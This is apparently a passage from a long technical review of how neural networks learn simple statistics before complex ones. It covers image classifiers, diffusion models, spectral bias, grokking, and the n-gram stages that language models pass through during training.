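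The main exception was SVHN, a dataset of photographs of house numbers. No network ever did better than chance on the first-order versions. Belrose and colleagues suspect that this is because the colours, fonts and backgrounds vary so much. If a 3 is as often light on dark as dark on light, for example, its average picture is nearly blank. Averages then don't help tell the classes apart, as in the exclusive-or example.

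The learning curves were similar across five model sizes of each main architecture, but the largest Swin had only 49 million parameters, so we can't conclude much about far larger networks. Picture size may matter more than model size. On a new dataset of 200,000 64 × 64-pixel pictures, the overall pattern was the same, but accuracy on the second-order pictures peaked somewhat lower. This may mean that networks learn to use higher-order statistics sooner when pictures have more pixels.

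### Image generators

All these networks were classifiers. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* applies the second design to diffusion models, which learn to predict the noise in a picture. A trained model can then produce a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

The researchers trained a U-Net, a common architecture for this task, on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs with 1,000 levels of noise. During training, they measured how well it predicted the noise in three kinds of test data: real photographs, Gaussian samples with the same mean, and Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance. The loss was at first the same on all three. It then levelled off on the samples that matched only the mean, but fell further on those that also matched the covariance. For about the first 1,000 steps, the loss on photographs was the same as on the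 samples with matching covariance. After that, it was lower on the photographs.

The same order appeared on CelebA, a dataset of faces, with 100,000 pictures reduced to 80 × 80 pixels. The curves were noisier, and the experiment used only two random starting points, compared with three for CIFAR-10.

The results match because the network behaved much like a linear filter for the first 1,000 steps. When each prediction is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, the average squared error depends only on the data's means and covariances, which are the same for the photographs and the Gaussian samples. The experiment rules out any noticeable overall benefit from higher-order structure during those steps, but it cannot distinguish between using simple statistics and learning a simple function.

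With 100 pictures per step, the separation came after about 100,000 pictures. As with image classifiers, this is far sooner than the single-neuron theory predicts for isolated higher-order patterns.

### Changing only the higher orders

Grafting covariances inevitably changes higher-order correlations too. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, used an edit that avoids this for textures that look statistically the same everywhere. Any picture is a sum of waves of light and dark, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). In these textures, the amplitudes determine the pairwise correlations, so changing the phases can alter higher-order correlations, such as those that form edges, without affecting the pairwise ones. People recognize a picture more by its phases than by its amplitudes, so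 a picture with the phases of a bird and the amplitudes of a snake looks like a noisy bird.

Ricci and colleagues trained a two-layer network to tell cotton from lace in patches of 16 × 16 pixels. They tested it on normal patches and on patches whose phases they had swapped between the classes. When the network first began to improve, it did about equally well on both, so it could not have been relying much on phases at that point, at least for these textures. Later its performance on the swapped patches got worse, so it had started to use the phases. No large gap separated the two stages.

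They also tested whether a network needs class differences in low-order statistics to start learning. When they set every amplitude to one, only the phases could distinguish cotton from lace. The network still learned, but it took considerably longer to start. When they instead gave both classes the natural amplitudes of one class, learning was much faster, even though the amplitudes still carried no information about the class. Experiments with ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 and on ten broad ImageNet classes gave similar results. A network can therefore learn higher-order differences without first using lower-order ones, and low-order structure can speed up learning even when it doesn't help tell the classes apart.

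In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) removed the low-order differences between classes from the training pictures. Giving all classes the same mean slowed learning for every type and size of network they tried, as expected if differences between the class means normally help networks learn faster early in training.

Removing the differences in covariance between classes had mixed effects. The researchers plotted validation loss against the amount of training data and used the area under the curve to measure difficulty, so a lower number means easier learning. In one version of the experiment on CIFAR-10, equalising both means and covariances raised this number from 7.1 to 11.4 for a simple fully connected network but lowered it from 5.1 to 1.7 for ConvNeXt. The edit transformed each class differently, which accidentally gave each class its own range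 of possible pixel values, and ConvNeXt learned to recognise these ranges. Two gentler methods avoided this problem but left some covariance information in place, and they sometimes slowed learning less than equalising the means alone.

This problem is less serious for the grafting test, because those networks never trained on edited pictures and so couldn't learn such traces. Refinetti's networks did train on artificial pictures, and each WGAN may have left its own traces in the pictures of its class. But a network that relied on those traces would do worse on real photographs, which don't have them. This would probably have shortened the period in which the networks matched normally trained ones.

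## Is spectral bias the same effect, and does simplicity really set the order?

The denoising experiment could not distinguish between a network that uses simple statistics and one that learns a simple function. A separate body of research covers the second possibility under the name spectral bias, which is the tendency of networks to fit the slowly varying (low-frequency) parts of a target function before the rapidly varying (high-frequency) ones. Frequency here means how quickly the output rises and falls as the input changes, not how often something occurs in the data, although that also matters.

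### Slow waves before fast ones

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a curve made of ten sine waves, the slowest completing 5 cycles over the input range and the fastest 50. During training, they measured what share of each wave's height the network had reproduced. The network learned the slower waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest.

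Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018), in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, independently found the same order and called it the frequency principle. One of their targets was a stepped version of sin x + 2 sin 3x + 3 sin 5x, in which the faster waves are again taller. They also found the order on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only along the direction in which the pictures vary most, because a full frequency analysis is impractical for functions with so many inputs. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, developed ways to measure spectral bias in modern image classifiers and found it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

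Spectral bias helps explain why stopping training early can improve a network. Rahaman and colleagues added high-frequency noise to the labels of MNIST digits. The network came close to the true labels after about 200 steps and only then began to fit the noise, which raised its error on the true labels.

### The kernel explanation

When gradient descent corrects the output for one input, it changes parameters that affect the outputs for other inputs as well. The neural tangent kernel measures this spillover. For a network f with parameters θ,

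K(x, x′) = sum over all parameters of ∂f(x)/∂θ × ∂f(x′)/∂θ

In a very wide network K hardly changes during training. If the loss is the squared error, and leaving out constant factors, the list e of errors on the training examples then follows

rate of change of e = −η K e

where η is the learning rate. An eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors that K rescales without changing its shape, and the eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. The error along each eigenvector shrinks independently of the others:

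error at time t = initial error × exp(−ηλt)

Suppose two training inputs are close together. The kernel is 0.505 between each input and itself, and 0.495 between the two. If both outputs are too low by the same amount, correcting each one also reduces the other's error, and λ = 0.505 + 0.495 = 1. If one output is too high and the other too low by the same amount, the corrections nearly cancel, and λ = 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01. With η = 1, the shared error falls to 1% of its initial size in 4.6 units of time (the natural logarithm of 100), while the opposite errors take 460 units to fall by the same proportion.

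This is why slow waves have an advantage. A slowly varying function has similar values at neighbouring inputs, so fitting it mostly means correcting errors those inputs share, while a fast wave requires the network to give neighbouring inputs different outputs. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proved that the error along each of the kernel's eigenfunctions shrinks at its own rate. It also showed that very wide networks learn lower-frequency functions more easily when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. In networks of ordinary width, the kernel can change as the network learns new features, so the formula is only an approximation.

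### The function and the data

Spectral bias concerns the function that a network learns, while distributional bias concerns the statistics of its inputs. Biderman and colleagues point out that neither straightforwardly generalises the other. The two differed in the single neuron that Refinetti and colleagues studied, which moved on to higher-order statistics while its function stayed simple.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose the class of a picture switches back and forth each time one pixel gets 1% brighter. That pixel alone determines the class, so interactions between pixels don't matter. But the function has a very high frequency, so a network would probably take a long time to fit it.

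For strings of bits, the two biases can coincide exactly. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral methods*, explain that the natural waves for such data are parities. A parity is +1 if the number of ones among some chosen bits is even and −1 if it is odd. The more bits it includes, the higher its frequency, since flipping any one of them reverses the sign. Now take a label y that is +1 or −1, with both classes and all strings equally common. The strength of a parity wave in the target function is

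⟨y × parity⟩ = ½ (average parity in class +1 − average parity in class −1)

The left side describes the function, and the right side compares a moment of the data between the classes. The order of that moment is the number of bits in the parity, so "low frequencies first" and "low orders first" are the same prediction here. In the earlier example with three pixels and an odd-or-even label, the target is a single wave of frequency three, and the classes differ only at third order.

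Parities are also a case where spectral bias does harm. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses it to explain why networks generalise badly on them: a network tends to fit its training examples with a low-frequency function, which gives wrong answers on new strings if the true function has a high frequency.

The match is looser for photographs. The amplitudes and phases that Ricci and colleagues studied describe waves of light and dark across the picture, not waves in the function that maps pictures to labels. Their networks also used amplitude before phase, which is different from using low frequencies before high ones. The two kinds of frequency are somewhat related, since Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that the spectral bias of image classifiers is sensitive to the low frequencies that dominate natural images.

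### When a faster wave comes first

In the kernel account the eigenvalues set the order of learning, and they depend on the data as well as the network. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, worked out what happens when some regions contain more training examples than others. For inputs on a circle, the time to learn a wave of frequency κ in a region with density p is proportional to

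κ² / p

If one region has ten times as many training examples per unit area as another, the network learns a wave of frequency 3 in the dense region in 9/10 of the time it takes to learn a wave of frequency 1 in the sparse region. In one experiment, a network needed 40 passes over the data to fit the low-frequency wave where examples were sparse. By then it had fitted most of the high-frequency wave where they were dense.

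Spectral bias also depends on the shape of the data. Rahaman and colleagues placed their inputs along a flower-shaped curve in the plane, and the bias towards slow waves weakened as they added petals. The network takes positions in the plane as input, and a function that changes rapidly along a winding curve may change only slowly across the plane.

*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille, 2026) offers a more general account. It studies extremely wide and deep networks whose initial weights let information about the input survive through all the layers. In these networks, the kernel becomes proportional to the correlations between the network's outputs for different inputs. If the inputs are not too large, those correlations stay close to the ones in the data, so the network first learns the parts of the target that line up with the directions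 in which the examples vary most. Deep linear networks similarly learn strong patterns before weak ones.

Usually the main modes are slow waves, but Combette and colleagues constructed an exception. They passed a single number through a layer of sine functions whose frequencies cluster around a value μ with a spread of σ. The eigenvalue for a wave of frequency ω is then proportional to

exp(−(ω − μ)²/2σ²) + exp(−(ω + μ)²/2σ²)

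With μ = 0, the lowest-frequency waves have the largest eigenvalues. With μ = 3 and σ = 1, the eigenvalue is about 1 at frequency 3 and 0.022 at frequency 0, so the network learns the frequency-3 wave about 45 times faster than the constant part of the target. This calculation is for idealised networks with fixed kernels, but it shows that a preference for low frequencies isn't built into gradient descent.

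Zhai (2025), in *Is the Frequency Principle Always Valid?*, also concludes that the principle is a tendency and not a rule. He studied networks with one hidden layer and inputs on a sphere, and found that some starting conditions let high-frequency errors shrink faster. This is partly due to how he measures speed. By the kernel formula, an error shrinks at a rate of ηλ times its current size. If η is 1, a low-frequency wave with an eigenvalue of 1 and an error of 0.001 improves by 0.001 per unit of time, while a high-frequency wave with an eigenvalue of 0.01 and an error of 1 improves by 0.01. The high-frequency wave improves ten times as fast, even though it will take a hundred times as long to lose 99% of its error. Rahaman and colleagues measured each wave as a share of its own height, which removes this effect. In Zhai's simulations, training the first layer's weights also sometimes made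 high frequencies emerge faster, which suggests a second cause.

### Common or simple?

If networks learn dense regions and strong modes first, simplicity may not set the order. Biderman and colleagues suggest that networks might just learn common patterns first. On this view, low-order and low-frequency patterns come first because nature, or the way people collect data, makes them common.

In language, it is hard to tell whether networks learn a pattern early because it is simple or because it is common. Every occurrence of "the cat" is also an occurrence of "the", so a phrase can never be more common than the words in it. Separating the two explanations therefore requires artificial tasks, in which researchers can vary how common a pattern is without changing how complex it is.

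| Comparison | If only commonness matters | If only simplicity matters |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common, one simpler | Both at the same time | Simpler one first |
| Equally simple, one more common | More common one first | Both at the same time |
| The complex one is more common | Complex one first | Simple one first |

In the first comparison, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network to report two properties of a 32-bit string: an easy one, the value of a single bit, and a hard one, the parity of four other bits. The network eventually got both right every time, but it learned the easy property almost at once and the hard one much more slowly. Each property was present in half of the examples, so frequency can't explain the difference. The easy property had a head start,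 because a linear probe on the network's last hidden layer could read it with at least 98% accuracy even before training.

The second and third comparisons appear in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026). A small network learned 64 tasks at once, each of which was to compute the parity of two bits. The most common task appeared 64 times as often as the rarest. The network mostly learned common tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between how common a task was and when the network learned it. In four repeats with new starting weights or a new choice of which tasks were common, the correlation was between −0.63 and −0.77. So when tasks are equally complex, how common they are affects the order of learning but doesn't completely determine it.

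In the third comparison, the tasks formed a hierarchy, with each "child" task one level deeper than its "parent". When the child was 1.1 times as common as the parent, the network did not learn it first in any of 96 cases. When the child was twice as common, the network learned it first in 7 cases, and when it was five times as common, in 73. The network usually learns the simpler task first unless the complex one is several times as common, so neither simplicity nor frequency explains the order on its own. How much more common the complex task must be probably depends on the setting. In a separate estimate from the same paper, each extra level added only 14% to training time.

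Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, derived a formula that combines the two factors. Their networks learned a mixture of linear regression tasks, each made up of several components of decreasing strength. The value of learning a component is

utility = how often the task occurs × strength of the component

Huang and colleagues call a task complex when its strength is spread over many components. Suppose task A makes up 85% of the data and task B 15%, and the components of each have strengths of 1, 0.25 and 0.11. Multiplying each strength by the task's share of the data gives utilities of 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09 for A and 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02 for B. A network with room for two components does best to use both for A, and it includes one from B only if it has room for a third. This ranking describes what a network of a given width retains at the end of training.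 Huang and colleagues expect learning over time to follow the same ranking, but their theorem doesn't prove it.

They also inserted new tasks into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, varying how common and how complex the tasks were. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex ones.

### Memorising before generalising

Networks trained on modular arithmetic can memorise the training examples long before they generalise. This pattern, known as grokking, seems to reverse the usual order. In the MNIST experiment with noisy labels, by contrast, the network learned the general rule first and memorised the noise afterwards.

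Grokking contradicts the idea that networks always find a general rule before they memorise. Whether it also contradicts the distributional simplicity bias is less clear. Suppose the task is to add two numbers on a twelve-hour clock, and all pairs of numbers are equally common. If the first number is 5, the answer is still equally likely to be any of the twelve hours. Neither number alone helps to predict the answer, except through chance imbalances in the training set. (On a clock with two hours, this task is exclusive-or.) The network needs both numbers whether it memorises the examples or learns the rule, so the number of interacting inputs doesn't predict which it should do first.

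The kernel formula doesn't explain grokking well either. In the formula, the network's answers change only while it still makes errors on the training examples. Once those errors are tiny, accuracy on new examples should stay about where it is. A sharp rise much later needs another explanation, such as internal features that keep changing or a penalty on large weights. The first explanation fits the steady growth of the general solution that Barez and colleagues describe.

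The starting weights can also determine whether a network memorises. Xu, Zhang and Xiao trained two networks on the same simple target, one with small initial weights and one with large. Both matched the training data, but only the one with small weights did well on new inputs. The other's output fluctuated wildly at the start, and many of those fluctuations remained between the training points after training. With such large weights, the low-to-high frequency order was also hard to see.

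### Stopping at the simple feature

A network that learns a simple pattern first may never learn the complex one. Shah and colleagues showed this in 2020 with pictures made of two halves, as *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts. Every picture in one class combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and every picture in the other combined a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to determine the class, but the trained networks relied entirely on the digit, so replacing the vehicle made no difference to their answers. Larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and combining several networks didn't change this.

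The loss gives a simple reason. When the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the right class, the push to raise that class's score is 1 − p. At the start p is 0.5. Once the digit alone brings p to 0.999, the push is 500 times weaker, so little is left to drive learning about vehicles.

However, the 2026 paper found that the networks were generally sensitive to the vehicle when the analysis kept only the top-ranked components of what they had learned. Information with no visible effect on a network's answers may still have shaped its internal features.

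*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) predicts when a network should move on to a more complex feature by adding the bits needed to describe a rule to the bits needed to correct its mistakes on the training set. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and is right 90% of the time, so corrections take 0.47 bits per example. A complex rule takes 1,000 bits and is right 99% of the time, so corrections take 0.08 bits per example. The complex rule has a smaller total after about 2,300 examples. Across a range of tasks, the predicted switching points had a 0.98 correlation with the dataset sizes at which real networks switched. The same reasoning explains the result with digits and vehicles, where both rules are perfect and the complex one therefore saves no correction bits, however large the dataset.

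Networks can also stay with simple features when better ones are available. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou et al., 2026) studied pictures in which fine texture matters more than shape, such as tissue samples and fabrics. The classifiers relied mostly on the broadest variations of light and dark, which often come from shading or the camera. Removing these variations from both the training and the test pictures raised accuracy by up to 10%, and by up to 40% when the test pictures had artificial fog. On CIFAR-10 the gain was only 0.6%. The problem appeared even in a fabric dataset with 350,000 pictures, although by the compression argument enough data should eventually make the finer features worthwhile.

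A network's limited size can have the same effect. Huang and colleagues repeatedly withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps and then reintroduced it. Small networks learned some of the task at each exposure but lost it again as training on the common tasks resumed. Wider networks kept more of it between exposures and gradually built on it.

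## Do language models pass through n-gram stages?

The distributional simplicity bias predicts that a language model first learns how common each word is, then which words tend to follow which, and only later longer combinations. Researchers have looked for these stages by comparing a model's predictions with n-gram counts, and by testing models on artificial text that matches the n-gram counts of real text but has no other structure.

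### From single words to pairs

The idea came from comparing networks with small children. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) tracked how four networks learned 611 words from a standard checklist of children's early vocabulary. Two of the networks were transformers: GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The other two were LSTMs, an older design that reads text in sequence.

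At about 200 points in training, they measured each word's surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability that the network gave the word in places where it occurred. An untrained network spreads its probability evenly over some 30,000 tokens, so every word starts at about 15 bits. For "lollipop", surprisal rose at first, because the network moved towards the word's overall frequency. The word is so rare that its frequency gives it a lower probability than an even guess does.

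Chang and Bergen then compared whole probability distributions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This number is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ:

KL(p, q) = sum over all tokens of p × log(p/q)

All four networks first approached the unigram distribution and then moved away from it. As they moved away, they kept getting closer to the bigram distribution, and later they moved away from that too.

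A network's later move away from n-gram statistics is stronger evidence of a stage than its initial approach to them. Any good predictor gives common words more probability than rare ones, so a network would come to resemble word frequencies to some extent just by improving. General improvement would not make that resemblance peak and then decline while the predictions continued to get better. The bigram stage is also more surprising in transformers than in LSTMs, because GPT-2 and BERT begin with random codes for the positions of words, so nothing in their design singles out the previous word.

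Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) extended the sequence to 5-grams in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 five times, each time from a different random start and with the data in a different order. The models' surprisals were most similar to those of a unigram model at around step 1,000, and then to those of 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models in turn.

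The stages also appear in the text the models generated. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens they generated were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, most completions were coherent sentences.

At the step when the models' surprisals were closest to plain word frequencies, a three-word phrase appeared throughout their generated text. The two measures can differ because generated text depends on the few most likely tokens, especially with the setting Chang and colleagues used, which favours them, while the correlation covers the surprisal of a million tokens, both common and rare. The onset of an n-gram stage therefore depends heavily on the measure.

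### Testing models on text made from counts

To test whether a network relies on n-grams, researchers have to alter the text, as they did the pictures in the image experiments. Belrose and colleagues made this possible by proving that fixing all n-gram probabilities up to some order also fixes all moments up to that order when the text is encoded as zeros and ones.

Language models do not compute with these zeros and ones directly. They first convert each token into an embedding, a list of learned numbers, and a second theorem covers this step. Suppose the embeddings were single numbers, 2 for "apple" and 5 for "pear". The average product of the first and third numbers in a text would be

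4 × P(apple, apple) + 10 × P(apple, pear) + 10 × P(pear, apple) + 25 × P(pear, pear)

where P(apple, pear) is the probability that the first word is "apple" and the third is "pear". Two collections of text with the same pair probabilities therefore have the same second moments after embedding, whatever numbers the model has learned.

The text equivalent of a Gaussian picture is text that has the right n-gram probabilities and is otherwise as random as possible. An n-gram model generates such text by sampling each token according to its probability given the previous n − 1 tokens. A bigram model of the four-sentence corpus from the start would generate "the dog ran" with probability 1/8 (3/4 × 1/3 × 1/2), although that sentence never appears in the corpus.

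Belrose and colleagues generated 4,096 such sequences for each order, each about 2,000 tokens long, from the statistics of the Pile, Pythia's training text. They then measured the loss of Pythia models of all sizes at each checkpoint. On unigram and bigram text, the loss fell to a low point between about steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The low point came earlier for unigram text than for bigram text. It was also higher, as expected, because independently drawn words are harder to predict.

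The average loss on such text splits into two parts:

loss on n-gram text = entropy of the n-gram model + KL(n-gram model, network)

The entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no network can reduce. When the loss rises, the network's predictions must therefore be moving away from the n-gram probabilities. For the Pile, the entropy is 2.89 bits per byte for unigrams and 2.04 for bigrams.

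The small corpus shows why learning more can raise the loss on bigram text. In the corpus, "sat" always follows "the dog", so a model that has learned this three-word pattern might give "sat" a probability of 0.99 and "ran" 0.01. In bigram text, "sat" and "ran" are equally common after "dog", so the model's average loss on the word after "the dog" is 2.31, compared with 0.69 for a model that has learned only word pairs. On the real corpus, the model that has learned the three-word pattern has the lower loss, 0.01 compared with 0.69.

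The loss on text made from 3-grams and 4-grams did not rise in this way. But the loss on 3-gram text leveled off at about the time when the loss on bigram text was rising, which Belrose and colleagues take as a possible weaker form of the same effect. Artificial text made from longer n-grams is more like real text, so whatever the model learns next should raise its loss on that text less. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second fall in the loss on unigram and bigram text to in-context learning, in which the model uses patterns from earlier in the same text.

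The curves were very similar across random starting points. Belrose and colleagues also retrained two of the smallest models with a much longer warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate increases. This had no consistent effect on the shape of the curves.

The episode is short and happens early in training. Pythia processes about two million tokens per step, so the low point comes after roughly 130 to 540 million tokens, within the first 0.2% of the 143,000-step run.

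For text, Belrose and colleagues ran only the deletion test, not the grafting test. The experiment shows that early models do well on text that has only word-pair statistics, and that later in training they depend on more than that. It does not show that changing the pair statistics of otherwise natural text would change an early model's predictions accordingly.

### The same sequence in other architectures

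All the transformers in these studies share a basic design, so the sequence might be peculiar to that design. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested this in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* by training 18 models, six each of transformers, Mamba and RWKV. Instead of the usual attention layers, Mamba and RWKV carry a running summary of the text forward from token to token. The models had 130 to 169 million parameters, and all three architectures saw the same text in the same order. The study also analyzed the Pythia models and a set of GPT-2 models that another group had trained, for a total of 1,418 checkpoints.

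Michaelov and colleagues tested the models on about 78,000 words, each in a natural sentence from the web that did not occur in the training data. They recorded the log-probability that each checkpoint gave each word and compared it with the word's n-gram log-probability in the model's own training corpus, for n from 1 to 5. If a run of words never occurred in the corpus, they used a shorter one.

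In every family, the correlation with unigrams peaked first, then the correlation with bigrams, and so on for rising n. As a model's predictions moved closer to those of longer n-grams, they moved away from those of shorter ones. In the 18 new models, predictions correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards, both between random starts and between architectures, so a Mamba model and a transformer at the same step gave much the same probabilities to the same words.

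The order was more consistent than the timing. Larger Pythia models generally went through the sequence earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models went through it later. The amount of text doesn't explain the timing either. Models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, processed about a quarter as many tokens per step as Pythia and still tended to reach each stage in fewer steps. A developer could use these results to predict which stage comes next, but not the step at which it will happen.

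Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-token prediction itself may determine the order of the stages, and that this order is unavoidable. The agreement between architectures supports this idea. But all the models learned from large collections of mostly English text, in which a few words are extremely common, so the evidence cannot separate the effect of the task from the effect of the text. The Mamba and RWKV models were also small and were trained on only about two billion tokens.

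### What "98% of the variance" means

The best-known number from this work is that three simple heuristics explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' behaviour. It comes from a regression, fitted separately at each checkpoint:

log-probability from the model ≈ a + b₁ × unigram log-probability + b₂ × 5-gram log-probability + b₃ × similarity

Similarity is how close the word is in meaning to the words before it. Michaelov and colleagues measured it with fastText, a published set of word vectors in which the vectors of related words point in similar directions. The variance explained, R², is the share of the differences between words that the formula accounts for. The weights b₁ to b₃ changed over training in three phases.

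| Phase | Weight on word frequency | Weight on 5-gram probability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rises sharply from about zero | stays flat or dips below zero | climbs to 86–98%, depending on the model |
| 2 | falls | rises sharply | falls sharply |
| 3 | settles | settles | settles or declines slowly, but stays at 50% or more |

The 98% figure comes from the end of phase 1, at the checkpoint where word frequency has its strongest effect. At that point a model has learned little except which words are common, so a formula that includes word frequency fits it well. The figure does not describe a finished model. For the largest Pythia models, the formula's fit kept declining late in training, while their scores on standard benchmarks pulled ahead of the smaller models' scores.

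An R² of 50% also leaves more unexplained than it may seem to. The formula's typical error is still 71% (the square root of 1 − 0.5) of the error from predicting the average log-probability for every word. With an R² of 98%, it is 14%. And the regression considers only the probability of the word that actually came next, not the probabilities of the alternatives.

The 50% figure is still informative, because finished models might have had much less in common with such crude formulas. The results were nearly the same on held-out words, and they hardly changed when the n-gram counts came from a corpus the model hadn't trained on. But real text follows n-gram statistics too, so a model could learn to predict text in a quite different way and its predictions would still correlate with those statistics.

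*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) makes a related distinction between describing a prediction and explaining it. Nguyen built a set of 378 rules that use up to seven preceding tokens. For each token, a rule either keeps it, ignores it or treats it as a wildcard. Given "Roxy loved to", one rule finds sentences in the training data that start with any single word followed by "loved to", and looks up what comes next. It predicts "play", as the model does.

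For each prediction of a fully trained model, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The rule and the model agreed on the likeliest next token 79% of the time on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories, and 68% of the time on Wikipedia. But he had to see the model's prediction before he could pick the rule. On TinyStories, a single fixed rule that uses the longest run of up to seven preceding tokens found in the training data agreed with the model 57% of the time. Much of the match therefore comes from the choice of rule, and the analysis doesn't explain how the model would make that choice.

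Nguyen found the usual progression from shorter to longer contexts during training. The models' predictions eventually moved away from rules that use four or fewer tokens of context, but kept getting closer to rules that use six or seven.

### Words that are not neighbours

Longer n-grams involve more words than shorter ones and also reach further back. The theory is only about the number of words. How often "dog" comes directly after "the" and how often it comes two places after, with any word in between, are both second-order statistics. Bigram text preserves the statistics of neighbouring words but loses most of what connects words further apart. So when Pythia's loss on bigram text rose, the model could have been learning three-word patterns or pairs of words that are not adjacent.

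Some evidence suggests that distant words affect a model's predictions early in training. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues, 2021) tested small GPT-2 models on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, such as "Galileo had talked to Bell" against "This car had talked to Bell". It compared their pattern of successes and failures with those of simpler models, including n-gram models and a bag-of-words model, which uses the preceding words but ignores their order. GPT-2 resembled the bag-of-words model more than any n-gram model early in training, but the n-gram models became the better match later.

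This is compatible with models learning low-order statistics first, since a model can combine the separate influences of many earlier words without using their interactions, but it doesn't fit a strict progression from unigrams to bigrams to trigrams. The comparison is also imperfect, because the bag-of-words model was a neural network, a GPT-2 without position information, while the n-gram models were tables of counts. Choshen and colleagues found that neural language models share tendencies that n-gram models lack, and these may explain some of the early resemblance.

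Rende and colleagues separated the two by making text that limits how many words can interact but not how far apart they can be. They used stacks of the factored attention layers described earlier. Two layers can express three-way interactions, and each further layer roughly doubles the number of tokens that the stack can multiply together. A stack of n layers can express interactions among up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens, which is 9 for four layers and 33 for six.

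Rende and colleagues trained these stacks to fill in hidden words, then used them to rewrite 620 test passages from TinyStories. They hid one word at a time and used the stack to propose a replacement, which a statistical rule accepted or rejected. After 20 rounds, they had a "clone" of the text for each limit. In the three-word clone, a story about a restless cat had become one about a boy who "was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

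They then trained ordinary transformers on the original stories and tested them on the clones. With a four-layer model of the BERT type, the losses on all the clones were the same until about step 6,000, even though they were already falling fast. After that they separated:

| Most words that can interact | Loss stops improving after about |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10,000 steps |
| 9 | 30,000 steps |
| 33 | still improving at 100,000 steps |

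The results were similar on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and with a two-layer GPT model that predicted the next token. The GPT model's loss on the low-order clones stopped improving within 500 steps.

This is the best evidence that language models learn in order of how many words interact, and not just in order of context length. It also agrees with the Pythia results where the two overlap, because the loss on text with three-word interactions levelled off in both and did not rise. However, the clones may keep traces of higher-order structure, as Rende and colleagues acknowledge, because the rewriting starts from real passages. They checked that 70 rounds gave nearly the same test losses as 20, which reduces this concern but does not rule it out. The number of layers also sets only an upper limit on the interactions a model has learned. A two-layer stack cannot express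 four-word interactions, but it may not have learned all the three-word interactions in the stories.

### Are early statistics discarded or built upon?

When a model stops behaving like a bigram model, it may have overwritten what it learned about word pairs, or it may have kept that knowledge and added to it. Belrose and colleagues speculate that small models forget some of their early n-gram statistics because they lack capacity, while large ones retain them. In their tests, the smaller models' loss on n-gram text began to rise again late in training.

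Michaelov and colleagues found that larger models moved further away from low-order n-grams, which looks like the opposite result. But they measured this on natural sentences, where a model can use longer patterns instead of word pairs. Belrose and colleagues used text in which word pairs were the only patterns available. A large model could retain the pair statistics but use longer patterns when the text contains them.

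The regression's weight on word frequency remains positive to the end of training, even when the regression also takes 5-gram probability into account. Fully trained models therefore give common words somewhat more probability than would be expected from the preceding four words.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, froze the parameters of a trained model and searched for a small subset that would produce bigram predictions with all the others set to zero. They gave each parameter an adjustable switch between 0 and 1, then used gradient descent to bring the output close to the bigram probabilities, with a penalty for every switch that stayed on. During the search, the switches settled at fully on or fully off. The embeddings, which convert tokens to numbers and back, were always kept.

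The researchers found such subnetworks in all the Pythia and GPT-2 models they tested, up to about a billion parameters. The match with bigrams stopped improving at roughly 10 million active parameters, regardless of model size. In the Pythia model with a billion parameters, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings had a correlation of 0.96 with bigram surprisals, compared with 0.63 for the full model.

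The first layer's MLP contained more of these parameters than any other part of the network. The MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, without attention. It is a plausible place for these parameters because a bigram prediction requires only the current token. In full models, the first layer also changes the activations abruptly, from resembling the current token's embedding to resembling the final next-token prediction. The subnetworks reproduced this change, while random subsets of the same size mostly did not.

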